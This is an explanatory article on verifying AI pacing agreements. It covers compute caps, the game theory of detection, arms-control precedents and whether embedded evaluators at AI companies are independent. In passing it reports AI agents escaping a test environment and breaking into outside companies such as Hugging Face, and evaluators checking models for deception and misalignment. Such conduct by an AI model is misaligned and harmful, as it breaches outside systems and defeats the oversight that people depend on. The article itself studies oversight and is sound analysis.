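# Verifying AI safety agreements, from evaluators inside laboratories to international inspection

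## Why AI safety agreements need checking

Verifying an AI safety agreement means checking whether companies or states that promised to develop artificial intelligence more slowly or more carefully are doing so. The field borrows from arms control, where rival governments have long inspected each other's missiles and reactors, and from bank supervision. Verification became a practical matter for AI in 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the leading developers, said publicly that development might have to slow down.

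A company that holds back an AI model for a week gives its rivals a week to win over its customers, investors and best researchers. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, from 80,000 Hours, explains that even if every company thinks a slowdown would make AI safer, none wants to go first. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, allowed for this competitive pressure in 2025 by changing its safety framework so that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without them.

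Companies sometimes slow down on their own. OpenAI stopped its largest training run for a few weeks in 2026 to tighten security and run more tests. In November Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, announced that his company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile commentary that quotes the announcement, notes that Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. It also reports that Google had released four frontier models (the most capable of their time) since mid-October. Both OpenAI and Anthropic set their own terms for ending these delays, and rivals can't tell from Anthropic's announcement whether the training would really have begun in November.

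Restraint that lasts longer, or costs more, probably has to be mutual. Each side then needs to know what the other is doing.

### Two companies and a cap

Suppose two companies, A and B, each promise to use no more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations on any single training run during the coming year. This is an *agreement*, which consists of a rule, the parties that accept it and the period for which it binds them. It is also a *pacing agreement*, since each company limits its development on condition that the other does the same. If A breaks the rule while B keeps it, A *defects*, whether openly or in secret.

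*Monitoring* is the continuing collection of information, such as electricity readings from A's data centres or logs of the jobs that ran on its chips. *Verification* means gathering and judging such evidence against the specific rule, for example by checking whether the logs show a run above 10²⁷ operations and whether they are complete enough for the absence of such a run to count as evidence of compliance. *Evaluation* means testing a model, or examining a company's practices, to judge capability or risk. An evaluator could find A's newest model dangerous even though A trained it well below the cap. *Enforcement* covers the consequences of a breach, such as a regulator fining A or a government cutting off A's supply of chips. If an agreement provides for no enforcement, B's only remedy is to stop complying too.

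### What there is to count

Developers make a large AI model by *training* it. In the first stage, *pretraining*, a program has the model predict pieces of text and other data, and adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers, its *weights*, to reduce the errors. *Reinforcement learning* usually comes later. The model attempts tasks, such as repairing a piece of software, a grader scores the attempts, and the program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Both stages use chips. If the cap covers only pretraining, A can move its chips to reinforcement learning without breaking the rule. The two companies therefore have to agree on what counts as a training run before anyone can check for one.

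*Compute* is the calculation that goes into training or running AI. Engineers count it in operations (FLOP, short for floating-point operations) or in chips over time, and converting one into the other takes a single multiplication:

operations = number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of that speed achieved × seconds

If each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations per second and achieves 40 per cent of this speed in practice, company A reaches the cap after about 96 days with 300,000 chips, or about 290 days with 100,000. B therefore has to learn how many chips A has and how long they worked on one run. The number of chips leaves traces outside the building, but the way their time is divided among jobs mostly does not. *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*, an opinion column in The New Indian Express, points out that nobody outside a building can tell whether its chips are training the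 next model or helping customers with recipes.

Advanced chips are still far easier to track than training methods. Few factories can make them, and a frontier developer needs tens of thousands, in large buildings with heavy power lines and cooling, but a better training method can pass from one researcher to another in a conversation. Suppose A's staff discover a method that halves the compute needed for a given level of capability. A run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations now achieves what a run at the cap achieved before, so A has kept the agreement without slowing down. A limit on compute is attractive because outsiders have some chance of checking it, but it only indirectly limits the capabilities that worry people. Arms control has made similar compromises. According to the same column, the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water,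 but not underground, because other countries could not detect underground tests from a distance.

A model can have large effects before its release, or without ever being released, because its developer's staff use it to write code and run experiments for the next model. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, warns that faster automation of research could widen the gap between the models a company uses internally and those the public can use. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day ban on using a newly trained model that advances the frontier for research on future models, with safety work exempt. Customers can see when a model goes on sale but not when it started helping to build its successor, so someone inside the company has to check that such a rule is followed.

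### From a statement to a plan

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the statement that opened the public debate, was also about internal use. Published on 4 June 2026, it describes how the company hands a growing share of AI development to its own models. Outlook Business names its writers as co-founder Jack Clark and Marina Favaro, who heads the company's research institute. They argue that the trend, taken far enough, leads to *recursive self-improvement*, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor without human help. They added that this had not happened yet and was not inevitable.

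Anthropic concluded that the world would benefit from having "the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development, as quoted in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. The Irish Times' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, lists the conditions Anthropic attached: several well-resourced companies at the frontier would have to agree, and they would need rules on what starts a pause, what ends it and who oversees it. A company could pause alone more easily, but the main result would be a change of leader, and if less cautious developers pressed on, overall safety might get worse. This is why Anthropic asked for a coordinated and *verifiable* way to slow down. Companies A and B are in the same position, since neither gains much safety by holding back unless the other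 is actually holding back too.

In an open letter on 28 July, "Pacing the Frontier", AI workers asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" with which developers could deliberately pace automated AI research, should that become necessary. They did not ask for a slowdown. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that senior executives were among the signatories. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, counted 1,224 names a day later and noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed the text; the number later passed 1,300. A week before the letter, OpenAI had disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into outside companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Sam Altman,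 OpenAI's chief executive, said afterwards, "We may have to pace the rate of AI development" (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026).

IFP breaks the letter's case into three claims: that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that doing so would pose serious risks, and that building the option to pace is a good response. It finds empirical support for the first, but much uncertainty about how far automation speeds up progress in general. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, later estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate. According to Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, some researchers doubted this result, partly because Anthropic had redacted so much of the data. IFP judges that the second and third claims rest more on qualitative argument.

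IFP also objects that "pacing" is vague and could describe many different policies. Nobody can verify a promise to "go slower" until the parties have said what they will measure. On ChinaTalk's podcast *ModelTalk*, the AI writer Nathan Lambert went further than IFP and argued that nobody can measure the frontier, although he still preferred "pacing" to "pause". IFP proposes an if-then approach that would specify in advance which automated research activities would pose severe risks, set thresholds for them, and steer people and chips towards safety work or wider use of existing AI once a company crosses a threshold. An inspector could work with these thresholds, provided that someone can write them down.

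### The three steps of Amodei's essay

In September, Amodei (2026) turned the general request into a plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He said he had changed his mind because AI's growing role in building the next generation of AI had made progress drastically faster since about the summer, and because the Hugging Face attack had shown what a swarm of misaligned agents might do with more capability. By pacing, he means that companies would take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had done so. This does not require halting training or technical progress. He thought that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. The plan has three steps, which need not be taken strictly in order.

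The first step is *Embedded Evaluators*, in which each frontier company commits to giving a team of outside assessors, such as METR, "ongoing, employee-like access". The team verifies that the company follows its safety practices and commitments, reports incidents, and helps to assess alignment (roughly, whether a model behaves as its developers intend) in finished models and the processes used to train them. Amodei calls this the key step for making any pacing commitment verifiable and cites a precedent in banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. Anthropic committed to it without waiting for anyone else. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that by late November evaluators had started work there and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence had recommended similar steps to the whole industry. The checking takes place inside one company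 at a time. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei's claim that evaluators can establish "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows the practices it says it follows. At company A, evaluators would be able to open the training logs and ask the engineers what a particular job was for.

Under *Democratic Coordination*, frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". Some of this is legally difficult because competitors who jointly limit what they produce run into antitrust law, and Amodei says that it will require government support. Giving evaluators access to each company separately is not enough to check such an agreement. If company A counts reinforcement learning towards the cap and company B does not, B gets a larger allowance than A even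 when both report honestly. The evaluators have to apply one method everywhere, and they have to reach companies that would rather not take part. In a passage quoted in The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, Amodei regards regulation of all US frontier companies as the most effective method of pacing because it covers the unwilling. Since laws take time, he wants companies to set voluntary standards in parallel, which he expects to go better with evaluators already in place.

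*Global Coordination* proposes that the United States and other democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, to the extent possible, "while taking seriously the challenges of verifying compliance". The New Indian Express describes four ascending levels within this step, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause. One level is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, which Amodei models on SALT, the Cold War talks in which the United States and the Soviet Union capped their missiles. The columnist objects that satellites can count missiles, but nobody has built a way to measure the speed of self-improvement. That seems right about the rate itself, but governments could limit inputs such as compute instead, though Amodei concedes, according to the column, that such limits may be "gameable". Whatever the limit, a government would need evidence it could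 believe without trusting the state that supplied it, and a way to look for data centres that the other side never reported. Washington and Beijing have so far agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which provides neither.

Much of the criticism of the plan concerns its author's interests. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks whether the AI industry should be allowed to regulate itself and points out that Anthropic, which is preparing to go public, is winning the race that its chief executive wants to slow. The American Conservative expects heavy rules to stifle new companies and protect established ones. Verification can show whether companies follow a rule, but it cannot settle this dispute, because companies may faithfully follow a rule that suits them.

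### A model, a company, an agreement

People use "verification" loosely for several kinds of work, and failing to distinguish them causes much of the confusion about what evaluators can promise. Checking a *model* means testing what one system can do and how it behaves when a task tempts it to cheat. An evaluator might find that A's newest model can carry out a cyberattack unaided. That finding is useful however much compute A used, but it doesn't show whether A respected the cap.

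Checking a company means comparing what it does with what it says it does. The evaluator reads logs, talks to staff and follows a training run from its first day, and may then report that no run in the company's records exceeded 10²⁷ operations. But the company might also have rented chips abroad through a subsidiary that appears in none of those records, and an evaluator could work at its head office for a year without finding out.

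Checking an *agreement* means establishing that A and B both follow the same rule, counted in the same way, and that neither has sites missing from its records. The evidence about A must convince B, which does not trust A, and A must be able to provide it without revealing its trade secrets to a competitor.

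## When the chance of being caught makes restraint rational

Company B wants evidence about company A, but what that evidence can achieve depends on what A would do if it were sure that B was keeping to the cap. A might cheat anyway, or it might gladly keep to the cap, in which case it would race only out of fear that B was racing.

### Temptation and fear

In the table below, A and B are both tempted to cheat. Each cell gives A's payoff first and B's second, and higher numbers are better. "Racing" means breaking the cap.

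| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B restrains, A gets 5 by racing and 3 by restraining. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by restraining. A therefore does better by racing, whatever B does. B reasons in the same way, so both race and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by restraining. Game theorists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*.

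Suppose now that the technology frightens both companies so much that each prefers joint restraint even to a lead of its own:

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

This is an *assurance game*, also known as a stag hunt. A's only reason to race is the suspicion that B will. If A thinks that B will restrain with probability q, restraint is worth 4q to A and racing is worth 3q + 2(1 − q), so A restrains if q is above two-thirds. Verification can give A that confidence without any threats. An inspector's report that B's chips ran nothing forbidden may be enough.

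In the prisoner's dilemma, the same report achieves nothing alone, because a company that knows its rival is holding back would still rather train and get 5 than hold back and get 3. The evidence must also lead to a consequence. If B will resume training as soon as it catches A, A can no longer count on the 5.

Outsiders can't easily tell whether AI companies are in an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma. Executives who call for mutual restraint describe an assurance game, and some of them probably mean it, but a company in a prisoner's dilemma would say the same in public because it gains when its rivals hold back. The political scientist Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, doubts that a handful of states would have much trouble with a pure assurance problem, since they could talk it through. In his harder case, two gunslingers would each most like to shoot the other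 in the back, but both prefer peace to a duel. Repeated dealings can sustain cooperation in many prisoner's dilemmas because a player can punish today's cheating tomorrow, but a gunslinger who has been killed can't retaliate. If a lead of a few months in AI could become permanent, the parties to a pacing agreement would likewise be unable to punish a decisive violation afterward, so they would need to stop it before it was complete.

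### How likely detection has to be

Let G be what A gains from a violation that nobody detects, and L what it loses if B detects it, both compared with keeping the agreement. If p is the probability of detection, cheating changes A's expected payoff by

(1 − p)G − pL

Compliance pays when this is negative, which means

p > G / (G + L)

In the prisoner's dilemma above, undetected racing raises A's payoff from 3 to 5. Detected racing lowers it from 3 to 1 if B responds by racing too. The gain G and the loss L are both 2, so any p above 0.5 deters A. With a larger prize and a smaller penalty, say G = 9 and L = 1, p has to exceed 0.9. Inspectors who catch four violations in five would therefore deter A in the first case but not in the second.

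Negotiators who can't improve the inspectors can raise L or lower G instead. A penalty that raised L from 1 to 9, such as the loss of A's chip supply, would lower the threshold from 0.9 to 0.5. B can also reduce G by keeping its engineers and chips ready to restart, so that A's head start would be short.

The political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, derive a fuller condition. In their model one state may arm in secret, another monitors it, and the two bargain again in every period. The arming state will keep the deal if

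δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k

Here λ is the chance that one period of secret work produces the weapon, τ is the chance that monitoring exposes the work, and k is the cost of the work. W is the value of conflict to the state once it has the weapon, V is what it gets if the deal collapses, and δ discounts future payoffs. S is the surplus that the deal creates by sparing both sides an arms race or a war, and the monitoring state can withdraw it if the other state cheats. The left side is the reward at stake multiplied by the chance of losing it, and the right side is the temptation to cheat.

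Monitoring does not have to be perfect in this model, because the arming state is already better off with the deal than without it. But monitoring must be closer if the state can arm quickly or if the new arms would greatly shift the balance of power. Coe and Vaynman note that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, since cheating changes the balance more when nobody is supposed to have any. By the same reasoning, a compute cap that lets everyone keep training models is easier to police than a complete halt.

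### Detection in time

The p in the deterrence condition counts only detection that leaves time to act. *Breakout time* is the time a defector needs to turn a violation into an advantage that others can no longer undo, so a useful check has to satisfy

detection time + response time < breakout time

Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) say in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* that verification should ideally give "early and reliable warning signs". *Early* means before a nation has gained any meaningful unauthorised advantage, and *reliable* means that detection is very likely. In *Proving the Negative*, an article on what arms control can teach AI negotiators, Daley (2026) calls detection of a forbidden run "information, not a warning" if it comes only after the developer has trained the model and copied it.

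Suppose A's breakout time is 120 days, B needs 60 days to restart its own training, and inspectors who never miss anything visit every 90 days. They will find every violation, but B can restart in time only if they find it within the first 60 days. A will start the day after a visit, so p is zero, whereas it would be two-thirds if A started on a random date. Unannounced visits at random intervals averaging 90 days would catch A in time with a probability of about 49 per cent, just short of what deterrence requires even when G equals L. If B could restart in 30 days, the same number of visits would raise the probability to 63 per cent.

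With some weapons, there is far more time to catch a violation. The naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s limited large warships, which took years to build, mostly in the open. Coe and Vaynman quote the British Admiralty, which was confident that it would soon hear "from one source or another" about a new battleship. By contrast, Company A, with 300,000 chips, would reach the cap in about three months.

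### What an alarm is worth

Inspectors also raise false alarms. Suppose that 5 per cent of the parties they check are violating the agreement, and that a check raises an alarm for 90 per cent of violators and 10 per cent of those who comply. Among 1,000 checks, 50 concern violators and produce 45 alarms. The other 950 produce 95 false alarms. So 45 of the 140 alarms, or about 32 per cent, are real. The remaining 860 checks raise no alarm, and only 5 of them miss a violation, so a party that passes is 99.4 per cent likely to be complying.

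An agreement that punished every alarm would mostly punish the innocent, and this also weakens deterrence, because compliance no longer protects a party from the penalty. If a compliant party suffers the loss L with probability f, the threshold rises to

p > (G + fL) / (G + L)

If G equals L, a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent raises the chance of detection needed to deter cheating from 0.5 to 0.55. Coe and Vaynman leave false alarms out of their formal model but accept that more frequent false alarms make a deal harder to sustain.

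It makes more sense to treat an alarm as a reason to check again. If the second check is as accurate as the first and independent of it, 81 per cent of the alarms it confirms are real. But requiring both checks to agree means catching only 81 per cent of violations (the figures match by coincidence), and the second check uses up some of the breakout time.

The United States and the Soviet Union argued over such second looks in early 1963. Seismologists could not always tell an underground nuclear test from an earthquake, so a comprehensive test ban needed visits to suspicious sites. The Soviets offered three a year and the Americans asked for seven. They never agreed on a number, which is one reason the Partial Test Ban Treaty did not ban underground tests. Daley points out that each number reflected a government's judgement of how much uncertainty it could accept, rather than seismology.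 Opponents of a ban also stressed that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. This was possible, but how well it would work depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction. Daley expects the same dispute over compute limits, where an opponent can present any imaginable evasion as proof that the agreement is unverifiable.

### Checks in layers

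Several mediocre checks can together catch as many violations as one good one. If three independent checks each catch half of all violations, the chance that all three miss a violation is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5 per cent, so together they catch 87.5 per cent. Wasil and colleagues call this a "Swiss cheese" model, in which one method catches what another misses. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) propose six "largely independent" layers for AI, ranging from security features inside chips to interviews with staff. They think each layer could verify compliance on its own if states built it fully, but note that engineers have yet to build or stress-test many of the technologies.

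This calculation assumes that the checks fail independently, but a cheat has every reason to look for a weakness they share. Suppose one violation in five relies on a site missing from the chip register that all three checks use, so none of them can find it. If each check still catches half of all violations, the three together catch about 76 per cent. If they all miss the same half, they catch 50 per cent and two of them are redundant. Some of the layers in Baker and colleagues' scheme seem exposed to this problem. Interviews and whistleblower programmes both need staff who are willing to talk, so a government that frightens its engineers into silence weakens both.

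Extra layers also cause more false alarms. If three independent checks each wrongly flag 10 per cent of compliant parties, about 27 per cent of those parties will face at least one false alarm.

### What else the inspectors learn

Letting inspectors in everywhere would raise the chance of catching cheating, but it would also show the monitoring state where the other side is weak. Coe and Vaynman argue that this is why arms control is rare. They show that if inspection revealed only whether a state was complying, two states could always reach a deal, however strong the temptation to cheat. With perfect monitoring, a state would see cheating at once and could respond exactly as it would have without a deal, so the deal would leave it no worse off.

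Under the *transparency–security trade-off*, the inspected state has to be open enough that it couldn't cheat with a good chance of success, but not so open that the monitoring state would rather exploit what it has learned, by attacking or by building up its own arms, than keep the deal. If preventing cheating requires more openness than the second condition allows, no amount of access will satisfy both states.

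Iraq after the Gulf War of 1991 is their most striking case. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it went on obstructing inspectors. The office that had hidden those programmes also ran Saddam Hussein's personal security, and inspectors wanted to search the palaces where he slept. Meanwhile, the United States was encouraging coups against him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Officials in Washington took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq was hiding weapons, and in 2003 the United States invaded.

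Negotiators can sometimes ease the trade-off. In the early 1980s, during talks on intermediate-range missiles, the United States proposed inspections of any missile-related site at any time. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually concluded that they couldn't accept their own proposal either, because Soviet inspectors would have seen too much. The 1987 treaty allowed much narrower access. A sensor at one Soviet missile plant would show whether a missile leaving the gate was of the banned type, without revealing the technical details of the others. Both sides accepted this system knowing that it might miss some violations.

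These cases make the trade-off hard to dismiss as an excuse, although Coe and Vaynman chose them and each had other causes too. Their counterfactual about Iraq is also open to dispute, since other scholars argue that no inspection could have proved the absence of weapons. Coe and Vaynman reply that inspectors could in principle have watched every possible site for a small fraction of what the war cost.

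The trade-off looks severe for AI because a large cluster of chips may serve commercial products, permitted research and military programmes at the same time. Daley warns that monitors who check the size of a training run could learn how fast a country can mobilise its computing and where its bottlenecks are. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) argues that information confirming compliance can also give the other side a military advantage, so better instruments may not help. An inspected state also has to consider what its rival could infer from stored records using the more advanced AI of a few years later. It may therefore hand over less data, which leaves more doubt about compliance and leads the rival to ask for more access. Daley wants channels that separate the compliance result from all other information and let the inspected party confirm what information left the building.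 Engineers are working on ways to check computing without exposing secrets, but he thinks it is conjecture whether any would work against a hostile state.

A neutral third party could inspect and report only whether a state complied. Both sides would have to believe that it would report honestly and that the other side's spies hadn't infiltrated it. The UN inspectors in Iraq did not meet the second condition.

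The inspected state's fear is an example of what Fearon calls a *commitment problem*. Two states may fail to reach a bargain they both prefer to fighting, because one of them would later have a reason to break it and no higher authority could prevent that. Here, the monitoring state cannot bind itself to ignore what its inspectors have seen.

Fearon's account of preventive war describes a commitment problem that better information does not solve. A rising state might offer generous terms to a declining rival, but it cannot commit itself to keep offering them after it has become stronger. If the expected shift in power is large compared with the costs of war, the declining state may attack first, because it fears the peace it will have to accept later rather than an attack. The states in this model hide nothing and understand each other's motives completely. *Will competition over advanced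 AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies the argument to states competing to build AI far more capable than people, and concludes that commitment problems in particular create a significant risk of pre-emptive war. Verification can help here if it supports limits that prevent the shift in power, but once a state is far enough ahead, the others can only use accurate information about its lead to judge how much they have to fear.

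### A treaty without inspectors

Some successful agreements, including the naval treaties and the first SALT agreement on missiles, had no inspections. Governments still checked compliance, using spies and newspapers for the naval treaties and satellites for SALT. The Biological Weapons Convention is a better test of whether governments can avoid the heavy burden of checking by relying on law, reputation and common interest, because its parties had neither inspectors nor a good way to monitor one another from outside.

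In 1969 Britain proposed a treaty banning biological weapons. Later that year the United States announced that it was ending its offensive programme, and by 1972 it had destroyed its stocks. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014) recounts that the British draft banned research and provided for on-site verification, but the United States and the Soviet Union deleted both provisions. According to Cross (2021), American officials thought Moscow unlikely to accept inspections, and the US negotiator described the result as a "gentleman's agreement". The treaty, signed in April 1972 and in force from March 1975, forbade states to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons.

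At the end of 1971, while diplomats were finishing the text, the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its programme. The programme grew to 40 or 50 facilities, many of them under a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat, and the Atlantic Council puts the workforce at around 60,000. At least seven or eight plants were ready to begin producing thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of an order.

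The breakthrough for Western governments came in October 1989, more than fourteen years after the treaty took force, when the director of one of the main research centres defected to Britain. American and British leaders and officials raised the matter with Moscow as many as fifteen times, and Mikhail Gorbachev, who knew about the programme, denied that it existed. Boris Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992. Russia agreed that September to open its military laboratories, but its negotiators stalled until the talks ended in 1996, and Leitenberg reported that the three main laboratories were still closed in 2014.

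In the deterrence condition, p and L were both low for most of this period. The treaty commits its members to cooperate with investigations by the UN Security Council, as NTI (the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US non-profit) explains, but the Soviet Union had a veto there. The United States had given up its own weapons before the treaty existed and did not threaten to rebuild them. Even after the defection revealed the facts, the American and British governments relied on requests for years.

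The Soviet leaders might have cheated because they thought the Americans were cheating too. If so, this was a failed assurance game, and inspections could have prevented the cheating by reassuring them. They had some grounds for suspicion, because until 1971 a US disinformation operation used a double agent to tell Moscow that a secret American programme was continuing. Leitenberg concluded from interviews with former Soviet officials and scientists that this did not influence the Soviet decision, though the Central Committee documents he obtained neither confirm nor contradict him. If he is right, reassurance would have achieved little, and only a good chance of detection followed by a real penalty could have deterred the Soviet programme.

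Defenders of the convention can argue that the alternative in 1972 was probably no treaty at all, and they may be right. Soviet intelligence never located an American programme that violated the convention, but the United States had renounced these weapons for its own reasons, so its restraint is weak evidence that the treaty restrained anyone. Verification would also have been difficult, because a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or weapons, and inspectors looking for weapons would see valuable commercial processes. AI agreements face a similar difficulty, although a large data centre is much easier to spot than a fermenter.

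Later negotiations on a verification protocol for the convention failed, partly over commercial confidentiality. In August 2026 a working group of member states was still discussing compliance and verification and had five negotiating days left to finish its recommendations, according to NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026).

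## What makes an evaluator independent

AI companies have begun to admit evaluators, but so far each company picks its own. If an evaluator reports that company A kept to the cap, company B has to judge whether the same evaluator would have reported a violation. An evaluator is *independent* of A to the extent that A cannot make an honest but damaging report less likely, or punish the evaluator for one.

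The deterrence condition for cheating companies also applies to a cheating evaluator. G is then what the evaluator gains by overlooking a violation, perhaps another year's contract, and L is what it loses if someone exposes the false report. Much of independence means keeping G small. But the condition covers only deliberate falsehood, and a company can also get a mild report from honest evaluators.

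### Six kinds of influence

A's influence over its evaluator depends on who selects the evaluator, who pays it, who sets the scope of its work, what other business the two do together, who can end the engagement, and whether staff move between them. An evaluator can be independent of A in some of these ways but not others. For example, A may have chosen an evaluator that takes no money from it, while a government inspector that A did not choose may hope to work there later.

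If A chooses its own evaluator, it can weaken the evaluation without bribing anyone. Suppose three honest evaluators use different methods and would find a certain fault in A's model with probabilities of 90, 70 and 40 per cent. If someone else assigns one at random, the chance of finding the fault is about 67 per cent. If A has read their earlier reports and picks the mildest evaluator, the chance is 40 per cent. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, reports in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November, and that in many cases it approves each member of their teams and chooses which employees they may speak to.

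OpenAI has paid some assessors in money or subsidised computing and says that payment never depends on a favourable result, according to the marketing blog Stan Ventures. This policy removes the most obvious incentive to report favourably, but an assessor may still worry about losing the next contract. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC (2026) that an auditor about to publish an unfavourable report has to ask, "Is my business going to dry up?"

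A company that sets the scope of an assessment can keep an evaluator away from the problems that matter, even if the evaluator is free to investigate anything within that scope. METR's first assessment under the November agreements covers misaligned behaviour in a single reinforcement learning run, OpenAI's largest. METR decides what to look for within that run, but OpenAI acknowledged that the scope was narrower than the broad survey METR had proposed. None of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, as thezvi points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, and Company B would need that kind of check.

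These agreements are also short. Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, has six people at OpenAI for four months. Transluce, a research lab that will examine OpenAI's alignment tests, has six weeks, and both sides intend to hold a second engagement of about eight weeks in early 2027. With terms this short, OpenAI could wait for a critic's term to end instead of dismissing them. A long fixed term that the company could not cut short would protect an evaluator better than a promise of goodwill.

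### An unpaid evaluator

METR says in *Featured Research* that it accepts no compensation for its risk assessments. Its funding comes from donations by foundations and individuals, with some support from the UK's AI Security Institute and a small income from a contract with the European AI Office. METR says it cannot accept donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, once described a looser policy, under which individual employees could donate if they were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of METR's funding.

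AI companies do give METR free access to their models and free *tokens*, the units of text by which they charge for use. Testing a model requires running it, so the tokens METR uses for evaluations are hardly a payment. But METR also uses "significant free tokens" for its own research and engineering, and a company could withdraw that subsidy. Barnes herself listed free access among METR's conflicting incentives. An outsider would need to know the cash value of the tokens to judge how much METR depends on them.

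An evaluator's independence can still be questioned when it works unpaid. METR assessed Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in September without pay, but Anthropic could review and edit the published summary, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. METR approved the final text. Critics including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, have questioned METR's ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. A ban on company money doesn't cover donations from people who have invested in the company, or friendships between former colleagues.

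Barnes worked at OpenAI before she founded METR. A background like hers can make an evaluator sympathetic to a former employer or suspicious of it, and it helps the evaluator know where to look. An evaluator who expects to apply for a job at the company next year may be more worrying.

### Evaluators with something to sell

On 18 September Anthropic named the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work, which involves attacking Anthropic's models to find weaknesses, assessing their alignment and testing their safeguards. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic pays for this directly and that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator”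 partnership* reports that Anthropic will also use other evaluators and that Accenture will also work for other developers.

Anthropic (2025) had already announced a joint business group with Accenture the previous December, and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on its Claude models. Accenture earns money by helping businesses adopt Claude, so a damaging report from Faculty could cost its own consultants sales. Anthropic presents the connection as an advantage, because Accenture knows how businesses use AI in practice. Accenture's size also offers some protection, since a company with revenue of roughly $70 billion a year can afford to lose one evaluation contract, though the joint business would be harder to give up.

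Financial auditing has faced this problem before. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services, and it collapsed the next year after an accounting fraud. The US Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, which barred auditors of listed companies from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit, gave the choice of auditor to a committee of independent directors, and made lead audit partners rotate every five years. Researchers disagree about how much consulting fees corrupt an audit. DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002) found no link between such fees and auditors' willingness to warn that a client might fail, whereas Frankel, Johnson and Nelson (2002) found that companies buying more consulting from their auditors managed their reported earnings more aggressively. Congress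 acted before this dispute was settled, partly because an audit that investors distrust is of little use even if it is honest, and the same applies to an evaluation that Company B distrusts.

Goodfire, the fourth of OpenAI's assessors, sells tools for *interpretability*, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. Its researchers will monitor OpenAI's training runs, help to remove unwanted behaviour and improve alignment. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that the "primary audience" for this work is OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire will publish some findings. The arrangement looks much like contract work to thezvi, who also relays a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The refusal suggests that Goodfire's founders have aims of their own, but the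 possibility of another bid gives them a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI.

Someone verifying an agreement has to inform people outside the company, including those who would use the information against it. A company that debugs models, such as Goodfire, has done its job once the customer has fixed the fault, even if nobody outside hears of it. Goodfire's work may still do more than any other assessor's to make OpenAI's models safer.

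### The evaluators' open letter

Also on 18 September, more than 100 AI researchers, including the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, published an open letter asking that embedded evaluators be "meaningfully independent". According to the Straits Times, the letter's minimum conditions are that frontier AI companies should not own or govern an evaluator, that the evaluator should have no other significant commercial business with them, and that it should accept no payment or other reward that depends on its findings.

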